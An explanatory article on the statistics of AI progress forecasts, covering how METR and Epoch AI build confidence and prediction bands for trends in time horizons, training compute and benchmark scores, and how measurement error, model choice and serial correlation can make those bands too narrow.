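# Are the uncertainty bands on AI progress forecasts too narrow?

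## What does the band around an AI trend claim?

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often start from a chart that plots AI systems by release date against a quantity that has grown quickly, such as the computation used to train them, the cost of that training, or a score for what they can do. The forecaster fits a straight line to the points, extends it past the last one, and shades a band around it to show how far off the forecast might be. METR, a group that tests what AI systems can do, and Epoch AI, which collects data on them, both publish such bands. A band of this kind is a statement about probability, and whether it holds depends on what the band is meant to contain and which sources of error the forecaster included.

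### From fast growth to a straight line

METR's time horizon, a widely used capability score, is the length of the tasks that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) puts it at 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (early 2025), a 3,300-fold rise. On an ordinary axis tall enough for o3, the early systems would all lie along the bottom edge. A logarithmic axis gives every doubling the same height, so the step from 2 to 4 seconds takes up as much room as the step from one hour to two.

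The log scale also has a statistical justification. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, points out that for quantities that cannot fall below zero and grow steadily, the percentage change is usually what matters, and errors on the raw scale tend to skew to one side. Taking logarithms usually makes the errors more symmetric. Training compute and training cost are both quantities of this kind.

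Growth by a constant percentage becomes a straight line on this scale. Let x be the release date in years and y the base-2 logarithm of the quantity. The line is

y = a + b·x

and the method of least squares picks the a and b that make the sum of the squared vertical gaps between points and line as small as possible. The slope b is then the number of doublings per year, 1/b is the doubling time in years, and 2 to the power b is the yearly growth factor. (With natural logarithms the doubling time is 0.693/b.) Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for the time horizon, which is 1.76 doublings, or 3.4-fold growth, per year. Training compute once grew much faster. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, whose work Kwa and colleagues cite, found a doubling every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or more than elevenfold growth per year.

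A point's residual is its vertical distance above or below the fitted line. On a base-2 log scale, a residual of +1 means the system scored twice the line's value for its date, and −1 means it scored half that value.

### Two kinds of band

All the textbook bands start from the typical size of the residuals, s:

s² = (sum of squared residuals) / (n − 2)

Here n is the number of points. The divisor is n − 2 because the fit has already used up two numbers, a and b, in getting close to the data. Write S for the spread of the dates, that is, the sum of (xᵢ − x̄)² over all points, where x̄ is the average date. SOWISO's *Inference about the Slope of a Linear Model* gives the standard error of the slope, the error one can reasonably expect in b, as

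SE(b) = s / √S

The growth rate is less certain when the data are more scattered and more certain when they span a longer period, so ten systems from a single year give little information about a trend.

The confidence interval for the line at some date xₕ, in the form Penn State's *SLR Estimation & Prediction* teaches, is

ŷₕ ± t × s × √[ 1/n + (xₕ − x̄)²/S ]

and the prediction interval for a new point at that date is

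ŷₕ ± t × s × √[ 1 + 1/n + (xₕ − x̄)²/S ]

The value ŷₕ is the height of the fitted line. The multiplier t depends on the stated level and the number of points. For 95% it is 2.45 with eight points, 2.23 with twelve, and close to 1.96 with very many. Under the root, 1/n accounts for uncertainty about the line's height at its centre. The term with (xₕ − x̄)² accounts for uncertainty about the slope and grows with distance from the average date. The extra 1 in the prediction interval accounts for the scatter of the new point around the line, which would remain even if the forecaster knew the line exactly.

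An invented example shows how the terms trade places. Suppose eight AI systems come out half a year apart, the slope is 1.75 doublings per year, and the residuals in doublings are +0.2, −0.4, −0.2, +0.4, +0.4, −0.2, −0.4, +0.2. Then s is 0.37 and the standard error of the slope is 0.11. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time runs from about 180 to 248 days, and the bands have these half-widths:

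| Date | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the data | ±0.32 doublings | ±0.95 doublings |
| Last data point | ±0.58 doublings | ±1.06 doublings |
| Three years after the last point | ±1.35 doublings | ±1.62 doublings |

In the middle of the data, nearly all of the prediction interval's width comes from scatter around the trend line. Three years past the end of the data, uncertainty in the slope contributes about two thirds of the variance, and the two kinds of band are similar in width. A long-range forecast therefore depends mostly on the estimated growth rate, and understating the slope's standard error makes the band increasingly too narrow the further ahead the forecast extends.

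The two kinds of band differ greatly in width close to the data. Penn State fits a line to skin cancer deaths by latitude across 49 US states. At 40 degrees north, the 95% confidence interval for the average death rate runs from 145 to 156 per 10 million people. The 95% prediction interval for a single place runs from 111 to 189, about seven times as wide. Only the confidence interval would shrink towards zero width with enough data.

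Carnegie Mellon's *Predictive Inference for the Simple Linear Model* (2015) shows that a prediction interval for a logarithm can be converted back to the original units by undoing the logarithm at both ends. An interval of ±1.62 doublings around a forecast of 100 hours becomes 33 to 307 hours, which is lopsided but has the same probability of containing the actual value. The same step does not turn a confidence interval for the average logarithm into one for the average number of hours.

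### What "95%" promises

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside intervals of a stated level. Of a hundred outcomes, about 95 should fall inside their 95% prediction intervals. A band is too narrow when its coverage is below the stated level, and too wide when its coverage is above it. Confidence intervals also have coverage, but it is the share of intervals that contain the true trend line. A confidence band isn't meant to contain the next AI system, so many systems falling outside it would not show that anyone had miscalculated.

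One miss is weak evidence about whether a band is too narrow. Even if ten 90% intervals are correct and independent, there is about a 7% chance that three or more will miss. But forecasts from a single fitted line are not independent. According to the Carnegie Mellon notes, the stated level is an average over many repetitions of the whole exercise, including the fitting. If a forecaster fits one line and checks many new points against it, coverage can settle above or below the stated level, and adding more points will not correct it. Comparing twenty later AI systems with the same fit is therefore closer to one test than to twenty.

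### What has to be true

Both formulas assume that the errors are independent, that the scatter is the same size all along the line, and that a straight line is the right curve. For the prediction interval, Penn State's textbook adds that the errors must follow the bell-shaped normal distribution quite closely. The textbook also restricts both formulas to dates within the range of the data, and a forecast lies outside that range by definition. Anyone who extends the band into the future has to add the assumption that the future will resemble the past.

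Independence means that a high residual at one point gives no clue about the next, as Massey University's *Serial Correlation* puts it in plain terms. When residuals close in time do resemble each other, statisticians speak of autocorrelation, or serial correlation. Take the eight residuals from the example above and put them in another order:

+0.4, +0.2, −0.2, −0.4, −0.4, −0.2, +0.2, +0.4

The points now start above the line, spend the middle years below it and finish above. The lag-1 autocorrelation measures this pattern. It is the sum of each residual multiplied by the next, divided by the sum of the squared residuals. It is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, for this order and exactly zero for the original order. A training method that lifted every system released over the following year would produce similar runs of points on one side of the line.

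Reordering the residuals doesn't change the fitted line, s, the standard error or either band, because the textbook formulas don't depend on their order. But it does change what we can learn about the trend from the data. Notre Dame's *Serial Correlation (Very Brief Overview)* illustrates this with six errors, four positive and then two negative. The fitted line tilts to follow the run and ends up closer to the points than the true line is, so the measured scatter is too small. The opposite run is just as likely, so the slope is right on average. But according to Penn State's *Time Series & Autocorrelation*, its standard error may seriously understate the real uncertainty. The size of the understatement depends on the strength of the correlation and the number of points.

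### Five sources of error

Bands can fail for reasons other than correlated residuals. A forecast from a trend fit can miss because the data points were measured with error, the points scatter around the line, the slope is uncertain, the fitted curve is the wrong type, or the trend changes after the forecast.

The first source of error is measurement, because every point on the chart is an estimate. METR's time horizon rests on 170 tasks, and a different set of tasks would give every system a somewhat different figure. Errors that differ from system to system show up as scatter, but an error that all systems share doesn't show up in the residuals. If the tasks are easy for their length, for example, every point is too high by a similar amount. Kwa and colleagues report that their errors are highly correlated between systems, so they trust the slope more than the time horizon of any one system.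 The level still matters for dates. If every measurement were off by a factor of ten, or 3.3 doublings, a forecast would move by almost two years at 207 days per doubling.

The prediction interval was designed to account for scatter and uncertainty in the slope. The possibility of having chosen the wrong curve is harder to account for, because a straight line and a gently bending one can fit the same dozen points about equally well and then diverge. Chatfield describes a case from the statistician David Draper, who examined ten econometric models of the oil price. Using data up to 1980, the models gave very different forecasts for 1990, and none of their prediction intervals contained the actual price. Draper estimated that only about 20% of the total uncertainty lay within the chosen model, which is normally the only part an analyst counts.

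The trend itself can also change. Kwa and colleagues expect that training systems to act as agents, and later the automation of AI research, would probably speed up the time horizon trend, while limits on computing power could slow it. Their chart of forecast dates leaves out both such changes and doubt about whether the test tasks resemble real work, though they say most of their uncertainty comes from these two sources.

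The textbook prediction interval includes scatter, slope and the unshared part of measurement error, but nothing for the wrong curve or a changed trend. Many forecasting methods include even less. freerangestats.info's *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) argues that a prediction interval should ideally cover every source of uncertainty, but that the standard ones for time series typically cover only the random scatter. The statistician Rob Hyndman, in R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), reports that 95% intervals from exponential smoothing, a common method that gives recent values more weight, may contain only 71% to 87% of later outcomes. At worst, they miss nearly six times as often as they should. Chatfield describes a similar gap for neural networks fitted to a well-known series of airline data, where errors on new data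 were typically about twice the size of errors on the data used for fitting. None of these were trend fits to AI data, so the size of the shortfall may be different for AI forecasts, but uncertainty was understated in each case.

### From a growth rate to a date

Readers of AI forecasts usually want a date rather than a growth rate, and the conversion magnifies small differences. The waiting time is the number of remaining doublings multiplied by the doubling time. Going from o3's 110 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes 6.5 doublings, a 91-fold rise, and reaching a working year of about 2,000 hours takes 10.1. Each extra day in the doubling time delays the working-month date by about a week and the working-year date by about ten days.

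The table starts from o3 in April 2025. The doubling times of 166 and 240 days are the ends of the 95% interval that Kwa and colleagues give, and 143 days is their estimate from 2024 systems alone.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | One-month tasks | One-year tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 days | 5.9-fold | late 2027 | spring 2029 |
| 166 days | 4.6-fold | spring 2028 | late 2029 |
| 207 days | 3.4-fold | end of 2028 | start of 2031 |
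| 240 days | 2.9-fold | summer 2029 | end of 2031 |

On the log chart, the lines for 166 and 240 days look similar over the first year. They are 16 months apart when they reach one-month tasks and two years apart when they reach one-year tasks. (Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for one-month tasks is mid-2029, later than the table's, because they extend the fitted line and o3 sits above it.) The 143-day row falls outside the interval. Kwa and colleagues have little confidence in this recent trend because it is based on few systems, but it would bring one-month tasks forward by about a year.

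People plan around such dates. Kwa and colleagues note that many leading AI developers have committed to using measured capabilities to decide which safeguards their systems need. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, advises US government agencies, Congress, research funders and AI laboratories. It proposes that planners set triggers for revising their assumptions, such as the point at which AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own. That trigger is nearly a time horizon, so a band that is too narrow would give planners false confidence about when it will be reached. Expert opinion is not a steady alternative. Between one large survey of AI researchers and the next, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer,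 to 2047. Sarma and colleagues also report that the field lacks forecasts that have already come due, which are needed to measure coverage directly.

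## How were the published bands on compute, cost and benchmark trends made?

Epoch AI and METR make most of their bands by fitting a trend line to a chosen set of AI systems and reporting a confidence interval for its slope, expressed as a yearly growth factor or a doubling time. The interval usually comes from a bootstrap. A computer draws a new data set at random from the original, refits the line, repeats this hundreds or thousands of times, and reports the range that holds most of the refitted slopes. The band covers only the errors that the random draws imitate. Epoch AI draws AI systems and METR draws test tasks, so their bands allow for different errors even when they look alike on a chart.

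### Training compute

One of the largest trend fits needs no random draws. Epoch AI regressed the logarithm of training compute on publication date for 428 notable AI systems published since 2010, and took a 90% interval from the textbook standard error of the slope. Compute grew 4.7-fold per year, with an interval of 4.3 to 5.2. (The headline on the same page gives 4.4-fold.) Three published numbers are enough to rebuild this interval: the slope b, the number of systems n, and R², the share of the variation in the logarithm that the line accounts for, which is 0.60 here. For any straight-line fit,

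SE(b) = b × √[ (1/R² − 1) / (n − 2) ]

With natural logarithms, b is 1.55, so the standard error is 0.061. A band of 1.645 standard errors on either side of b gives growth of 4.25 to 5.2, which matches the published figures to within rounding.

The interval is narrow even though the data are widely scattered. GPT-4o and Octo-Base, a robotics system, came out a week apart in May 2024, and Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute differ by a factor of 65,000. Hundreds of points spread over 15 years average out much of this scatter, provided that their errors are independent. The errors of some entries clearly aren't, since three versions of NVIDIA's NVLM system share a publication date and a compute estimate but count as three observations. Epoch AI also assumes that its compute estimates are unbiased, so the interval doesn't account for an error shared by all of them.

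Forecasters care more about the largest systems. In an update with data to May 2024, Epoch AI defined frontier systems as those in its database of 333 notable systems that were in the top ten by training compute when they came out. Their compute grew 5.3-fold per year from 2010, with a 90% interval of 4.9 to 5.7. After a slowdown around 2018, the rate was 4.2-fold, with an interval of 3.6 to 4.9. Both intervals come from a bootstrap with 1,000 resamples. Each resample has as many entries as the original list, drawn from it with replacement, so one system may appear three times while another is missing. On average, about 37% of the systems are missing from each resample.

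This bootstrap procedure drops the textbook assumptions of normally distributed errors and equal scatter along the line, but it still treats the systems as independent, because each draw takes no account of the others. Suppose an investment boom raised the compute of all ten frontier systems released in some year. Some resamples will contain more of those ten systems and some fewer, but none will show what the data would have looked like without the boom. The bootstrap therefore treats the boom as ten separate pieces of evidence, although it was a single event.

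The choice of systems can affect the growth estimate more than the uncertainty the interval covers. Epoch AI previously defined frontier systems as those at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average compute within a two-year window. Applied to the same database and period, that definition gives growth of 3.7-fold per year, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 4.0, which doesn't overlap with the top-ten interval of 4.9 to 5.7. Over five years, the two central rates would multiply compute by about 690 and 4,200 respectively. Each interval may be right for its own set of systems, but neither covers uncertainty about which set a forecaster should extrapolate from. The exact cut-off matters much less, since any from the top 5 to the top 20 gives growth between 5.15-fold and 5.44-fold per year.

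The same bootstrap produces very wide intervals when data are scarce. For notable systems published between February 2022 and May 2024, compute grew 4.4-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 11.8. Over five years, the lower rate would multiply compute by about 8 and the upper rate by about 230,000. For OpenAI's flagship GPT systems alone, Epoch AI found 10.9-fold growth a year, with an interval of 4.0 to 62.6, and called the trend "incredibly noisy". That fit uses five systems, which allow only 126 different resamples, so a few unusual combinations determine the ends of the interval. The narrow bands come from long series with many points, where the assumption of independence also has the most influence on the result.

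### Hardware, training time and price

Training compute depends on how fast each chip is, how many chips a developer uses and how long they run. Epoch AI fitted a separate line to each of these, again for the largest systems of their time, and resampled the systems 500 times.

| Quantity | Growth per year | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the hardware | 1.41-fold | 1.36 to 1.48 |
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50 to 1.91 |
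| Training time | 1.53-fold | 1.37 to 1.71 |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17-fold | 3.74 to 4.62 |

These intervals run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so they should miss twice as often as Epoch AI's usual 90% intervals. If the refitted slopes follow a normal distribution, the equivalent 90% interval is 28% wider on the log scale. For training compute, that interval is about 3.6 to 4.8.

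The first three growth rates multiply to 3.6, less than the 4.17 measured directly. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data, because some systems lack a figure for chips or training time, so each rate is estimated from a different subset of systems. Most results barely change with the starting year. But if the data start in 2017 instead of 2018, hardware speed grows 1.6-fold per year, outside the interval in the table.

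Most of the growth in compute came from higher spending, according to Epoch AI, and the rest from better hardware. In a separate analysis of how long training runs can get, Epoch AI puts the improvement in hardware price-performance, the computing power that a dollar buys, at 1.35-fold per year, with an interval of 1.25 to 1.47. In relative terms this interval is about as wide as the one for frontier compute. The consequences for dates are very different, because the trend is so much slower:

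| Trend | Growth per year | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training compute | 5.3-fold (4.9 to 5.7) | 1.4 years (1.3 to 1.4) |
| Hardware price-performance | 1.35-fold (1.25 to 1.47) | 7.7 years (6.0 to 10.3) |

The same analysis shows how uncertainty builds up when a forecast combines several trends. A developer gains little from a very long training run, because a competitor who starts later with better chips and algorithms will overtake it. Epoch AI estimates that the longest worthwhile run lasts 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2. It also fitted a line to the training times of 38 language models released after 2020, each among the five largest at publication, and found growth of 1.4-fold per year (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5). To forecast when training runs will reach the longest worthwhile length, it repeatedly paired a random draw from the bootstrapped trend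 with a random draw for that length and calculated the date when the trend would reach it. The median date was May 2027, and the 90% interval ran from August 2025 to September 2029. That interval is four years wide, even though the growth rate for training time looks precise. Even this band assumes that hardware and software keep improving at their historical rates.

### From test runs to a doubling time

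Each AI system's compute is a single estimate, while its time horizon is calculated from hundreds of test runs using a statistical model. Time horizons therefore have a larger measurement error, and METR's bootstrap mainly measures this error.

Kwa and colleagues first timed skilled professionals on the tasks and used the geometric mean time of the successful attempts as each task's length. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human time. Each AI system then attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure.

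The next step was to fit a curve to each system's results. The predicted probability of success on a task of length t is

p = 1 / [ 1 + (t/h)^β ]

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length. The probability of success is one half when t equals h, so h is the time horizon. β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues report that the length at which systems succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. A factor of five corresponds to a β of 0.86. A system with that β would succeed on 36% of tasks twice as long as its horizon and 12% of tasks ten times as long. Some tasks are closely related, such as crosswords of different sizes, so Kwa and colleagues grouped tasks into families and gave each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n.

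They then regressed the logarithm of the horizon on release date for the 12 frontier systems, which gave the doubling time of 207 days. To get the interval, they drew task families at random with replacement, then tasks within each chosen family, then runs within each chosen task. After each draw they recalculated the horizons and the trend line. The middle 95% of the doubling times from 10,000 repetitions ran from 166 to 240 days. One of the main authors estimates in a later note for METR that the whole pipeline takes roughly 300,000 logistic fits, which is one reason the team has kept to a simple curve.

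Drawing whole families accounts for dependence between similar tasks. If a system is good at one crossword, it will probably be good at the next, so a bootstrap that drew single tasks would overstate how much evidence the crosswords provide. The bootstrap makes no comparable adjustment along the time axis. The same 12 AI systems are in all 10,000 repetitions, so the interval shows how much the doubling time could change with different tasks but not with different AI systems. It also doesn't reflect the systems' scatter around the trend line.

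If the residuals are independent, leaving out the scatter of the systems around the trend makes METR's interval only modestly too narrow. Kwa and colleagues report an R² of at least 0.96. With 12 points and an R² of exactly 0.96, the textbook formula gives a 95% interval for the doubling time of 181 to 242 days from the scatter alone. If the scatter were entirely separate from the measurement error already in METR's interval, including it would make the interval about a quarter wider. Some of the scatter is itself measurement error, so the true increase should be smaller.

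### What the sensitivity analysis adds

Kwa and colleagues did resample AI systems in a separate analysis of the date when the trend reaches one-month tasks. They perturbed the data 10,000 times for each of several sources of error. They resampled the tasks in one test, the runs in another and the AI systems in a third. In a fourth they changed the task weights and the settings of the logistic fit, and in a fifth they multiplied each task's length by a random factor typical of the variation between human attempts.

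Resampling the systems matters because few of them are old. GPT-2 is the only one from 2019, and drawing 12 systems from the 12 with replacement leaves it out 35% of the time. The early end of the line then depends on GPT-3. This test therefore includes the scatter that the 166-to-240-day interval omits, and it shows how much the slope depends on one or two systems. It still draws each system independently, as Epoch AI's bootstrap does.

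The resulting 80% interval for one-month tasks runs from mid-2028 to mid-2030, although the later end is mid-2031 in the paper's introduction. This interval, too, leaves out future changes in the trend, and Kwa and colleagues warn that real forecasts "will have larger error than this naive extrapolation". They also considered models in which the growth rate varies at random, but left this work out of the paper. Such models often have large uncertainties, which they think may be appropriate for a long-term prediction interval. METR did not intend the shaded region on its chart to be used as a prediction interval.

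The intervals for single systems are much wider than the interval for the trend. In a later note, the METR author discusses Claude Opus 4.5, which had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author has "no idea" whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, but still stands by the slope of the trend. Horizons have grown several thousandfold since 2019, so a twofold error in one of them changes the estimated growth rate only slightly.

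### A new set of tasks

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though only 5 of the 31 have measured human times. The extra tasks narrowed the intervals for the strongest systems. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

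| Period | Old doubling time | New doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |

The new tasks changed the recent trend because they lowered the estimates for early systems and raised those for later ones. The measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The difference of 34 days per doubling adds up to about seven months over the 6.5 doublings between o3 and one-month tasks.

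The full-period figure is weaker evidence of stability than it appears. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so both fits use the original values for those three systems, and the earliest points strongly affect the slope. METR also found that the new full-period trend was slightly less linear.

The new estimate of 131 days is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211. METR points out that the old interval describes the change to expect from an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two sets overlap heavily. About two thirds of the 228 tasks in the new suite were already in the old one. If both suites were random samples from the same pool, the estimate should therefore have moved less. METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The set of AI systems also changed somewhat. A bootstrap can only draw from existing tasks,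 so its interval can't cover a change in the kind of task that METR writes.

### Modelling choices

METR examined its other assumptions in a March 2026 note, after finding that a penalty in its logistic fit had made the success curves too shallow. According to METR, removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent systems by up to 20% and had less effect on early ones. The note then tries other reasonable choices, mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, about 12 hours.

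| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Different tasks (the existing bootstrap) | often a factor of 2 either way |
| Other curves for success against task length | up to 35% lower for recent systems |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10% to 15% lower for recent systems |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | perhaps 25% to 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 |

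The choice of curve matters because AI systems sometimes fail very easy tasks. A steep logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so a few of them make the fitted curve shallower and move the point where it crosses 50% to longer tasks. When METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance was now strictly better.

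The errors in task length are large too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The longest tasks on the list probably rank as longest partly because someone overestimated their length. To estimate how much these errors matter, METR added noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to a case without noise. The result is very uncertain, because adding about as much noise as the data already contain had no effect in some simulations and raised the horizon by 150% in others.

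Most of these alternatives stay inside the existing intervals, and the note still treats the choice of tasks as the main source of uncertainty. But nearly all of them lower the horizons of recent systems and have less effect on earlier ones. Errors of this kind make a fitted trend too steep instead of cancelling out. At 131 days per doubling, three years of progress amounts to 8.4 doublings. If the true horizon at the end of that period were 30% lower, and the error had grown steadily from zero, there would have been roughly 7.8 doublings, or one about every 139 days.

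An independent reanalysis also found that the trend is more robust than the individual horizons it is based on. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through to the end of METR's calculation. The intervals for individual horizons became 14% wider, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the measured lengths of those tasks would be too short, and the doubling time could change. This possible bias remains untested.

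The logistic curve also assumes that difficulty for an AI system rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) replaced that line with a flexible curve, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. On that curve, difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes and is close to a straight line elsewhere. A system therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Kwa and colleagues' estimates place systems from GPT-4 to the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet within the flat stretch, so some of the rapid growth in horizons during 2024 may come from the time scale rather than from faster improvement. METR's bootstrap keeps the straight line in every repetition, so its bands don't account for this possibility.

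AI capabilities have become harder to measure as systems approach the limits of the test. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also warns that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The newest points are therefore the least certain, and they strongly influence the slope of a recent trend.

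### Combining many benchmarks

A single benchmark stops being informative once AI systems score close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by joining 38 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI uses a rescaled and regularly updated version of their method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each AI system has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

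score = 1 / [ 1 + e^(−α(C − D)) ]

A system whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. Ho and colleagues chose the values of C, D and α that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 systems, without using release dates. On their scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

For the error bar on each score, Ho and colleagues used the distance they could move that system's capability before the overall fit became 5% worse. This error bar shows roughly how tightly the data constrain the estimate, but it has no stated probability of containing the true value, so nobody can check its coverage.

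Ho and colleagues estimate that the record score at release rose by 0.55 units each year, and their 95% interval for that rate runs from 0.45 to 0.67. They found that one unit corresponds to multiplying METR's time horizon by about 40, so horizons grow 7.6-fold per year, with a range of 5.3 to 11.8. They forecast a horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The interval on yearly improvement extends about 20% either side of the estimate, and after three years this leads to a forecast whose upper end is about 11 times its lower end.

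The widest band in their paper concerns algorithmic efficiency, the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. The estimate takes two steps. Ho and colleagues first assume that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute F:

C = k × log F + b

Better algorithms raise b. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama systems, with four systems in each, because systems within a family share the same algorithms and data. The average k was 0.168. The second step used this k to calculate b for other frontier systems, and b rose by 0.297 per year. The yearly saving in compute is then e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold.

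Since k is in the denominator of an exponent, small differences in it have large effects. With b rising by 0.297 per year, a k of 0.20 gives a 4.4-fold saving and a k of 0.12 gives a 12-fold saving. The three Llama families have values across just that range:

| Family used for k | k | Yearly saving | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
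| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

Ho and colleagues report an overall range of 1 to 50, from the lowest end of the three intervals to the highest. A value of 1 would mean that algorithms had not improved. A second version of the estimate, based on the systems with the best algorithms instead of the most capable systems, gives a ninefold saving and a range of 3 to 40.

This range is much wider than the others because it includes a disagreement between data sets. If Ho and colleagues had used only the Llama family, they would have reported 2 to 10 and had no sign that Llama 3.1 implied something else. They find the Llama 3.1 result suspicious and can't explain it, but kept it because they had no strong reason to remove it. But readers may never see the range. In its plain-language account of the method, Epoch AI says developers need "around six times less training compute" each year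 and gives no interval.

### The bands side by side

The table below lists the main intervals and the sources of error each one covers. "Slope" means the interval covers error in the estimated slope from having few, scattered data points, assuming the points are independent. The stated confidence levels differ, so the widths are not directly comparable. All of the intervals are for growth rates or dates calculated from them. None is a prediction interval for the next AI system or allows for a later change in the trend.

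| Trend | Data | Source of the interval | Estimate and interval | Errors covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, notable systems (Epoch AI) | 428 systems | Standard error of the slope | 4.7-fold per year (4.3 to 5.2), 90% | Slope |
| Compute, frontier systems (Epoch AI) | Top 10 at release, from 333 systems | 1,000 resamples of AI systems | 5.3-fold per year (4.9 to 5.7), 90% | Slope |
| Number of chips (Epoch AI) | Largest systems at release | 500 resamples of AI systems | 1.69-fold per year (1.50 to 1.91), 80% | Slope |
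| Training time (Epoch AI) | 38 systems | Resampled regression | 1.4-fold per year (1.3 to 1.5), 90% | Slope |
| Time horizon since 2019 (Kwa and colleagues) | 12 systems, 170 tasks | 10,000 resamples of task families, tasks and runs | 207 days per doubling (166 to 240), 95% | Measurement |
| Time horizon since 2023 (METR) | 11 systems, 228 tasks | Resamples of task families, tasks and runs | 131 days per doubling (107 to 161), 95% | Measurement |
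| Date of one-month tasks (Kwa and colleagues) | 12 systems, 170 tasks | Resamples of tasks, runs and AI systems, plus varied settings | Mid-2029 (mid-2028 to mid-2030), 80% | Measurement, slope |
| Capability score (Ho and colleagues) | Record-setting systems, from 179 | Confidence interval for the trend | 0.55 units per year (0.45 to 0.67), 95% | Slope |
| Algorithmic efficiency (Ho and colleagues) | 12 Llama systems for k, frontier systems for b | Lowest and highest ends of three 95% intervals | 6-fold per year (1 to 50) | Slope, and part of the doubt about the curve |

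## How much does serial correlation widen a band?

Epoch AI's bootstraps and the textbook formula both treat the AI systems on a chart as independent data points. If errors close in time resemble each other, the resulting standard error of the slope is usually too small. With moderate correlation and a dozen points, the interval for the slope should be roughly 1.7 times as wide. If errors never fade, it should be about four times as wide, and the forecast should also start from a different point.

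### Errors that fail to cancel

Suppose each point lies on a true trend line, a + b·x, plus an error e. The least-squares slope then equals the true slope plus a weighted sum of the errors:

b̂ = b + Σ wᵢeᵢ, with wᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄)/S

S is again the spread of the dates. Late points have positive weights, so a late system that scores too high steepens the line. Early points have negative weights, so an early system that scores too high flattens it. Points near the middle have little effect on the slope.

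When neighbouring errors tend to share a sign, two errors late in the series tend to push the slope the same way, whereas independent errors often partly cancel. The variance of the sum of two errors is 2σ²(1 + ρ), where σ² is the variance of each error and ρ is the correlation between them. At ρ = 0.5 this is 3σ², compared with 2σ² for independent errors.

To add up all the pairs, we need to assume how quickly the resemblance fades. The simplest assumption is first-order autocorrelation, in which each error is ρ times the previous one plus a fresh random shock. Errors k steps apart then have a correlation of ρᵏ. For evenly spaced dates, correlation multiplies the variance of the slope by

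1 + 2 × Σ cₖρᵏ, with cₖ = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ₊ₖ − x̄)/S

where the first sum runs over every gap k from 1 to n − 1. In a long series, cₖ is close to 1 for all the gaps at which ρᵏ still matters. The expression then becomes 1 + 2(ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …), which equals

(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

The variance inflation factor is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.5 it is 3, so the interval becomes √3, or about 1.73, times as wide. Dividing the number of points by this factor gives the effective sample size, so twelve points with ρ = 0.5 carry about as much information as four independent ones.

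*Data Analysis Toolkit #11* (Kirchner, 1996), a set of teaching notes on environmental data, reports simulations of 100-point series with no trend. With serial correlation of ρ = 0.5, a test that should find a false trend 5% of the time found one about 30% of the time, so 95% confidence intervals for the slope contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

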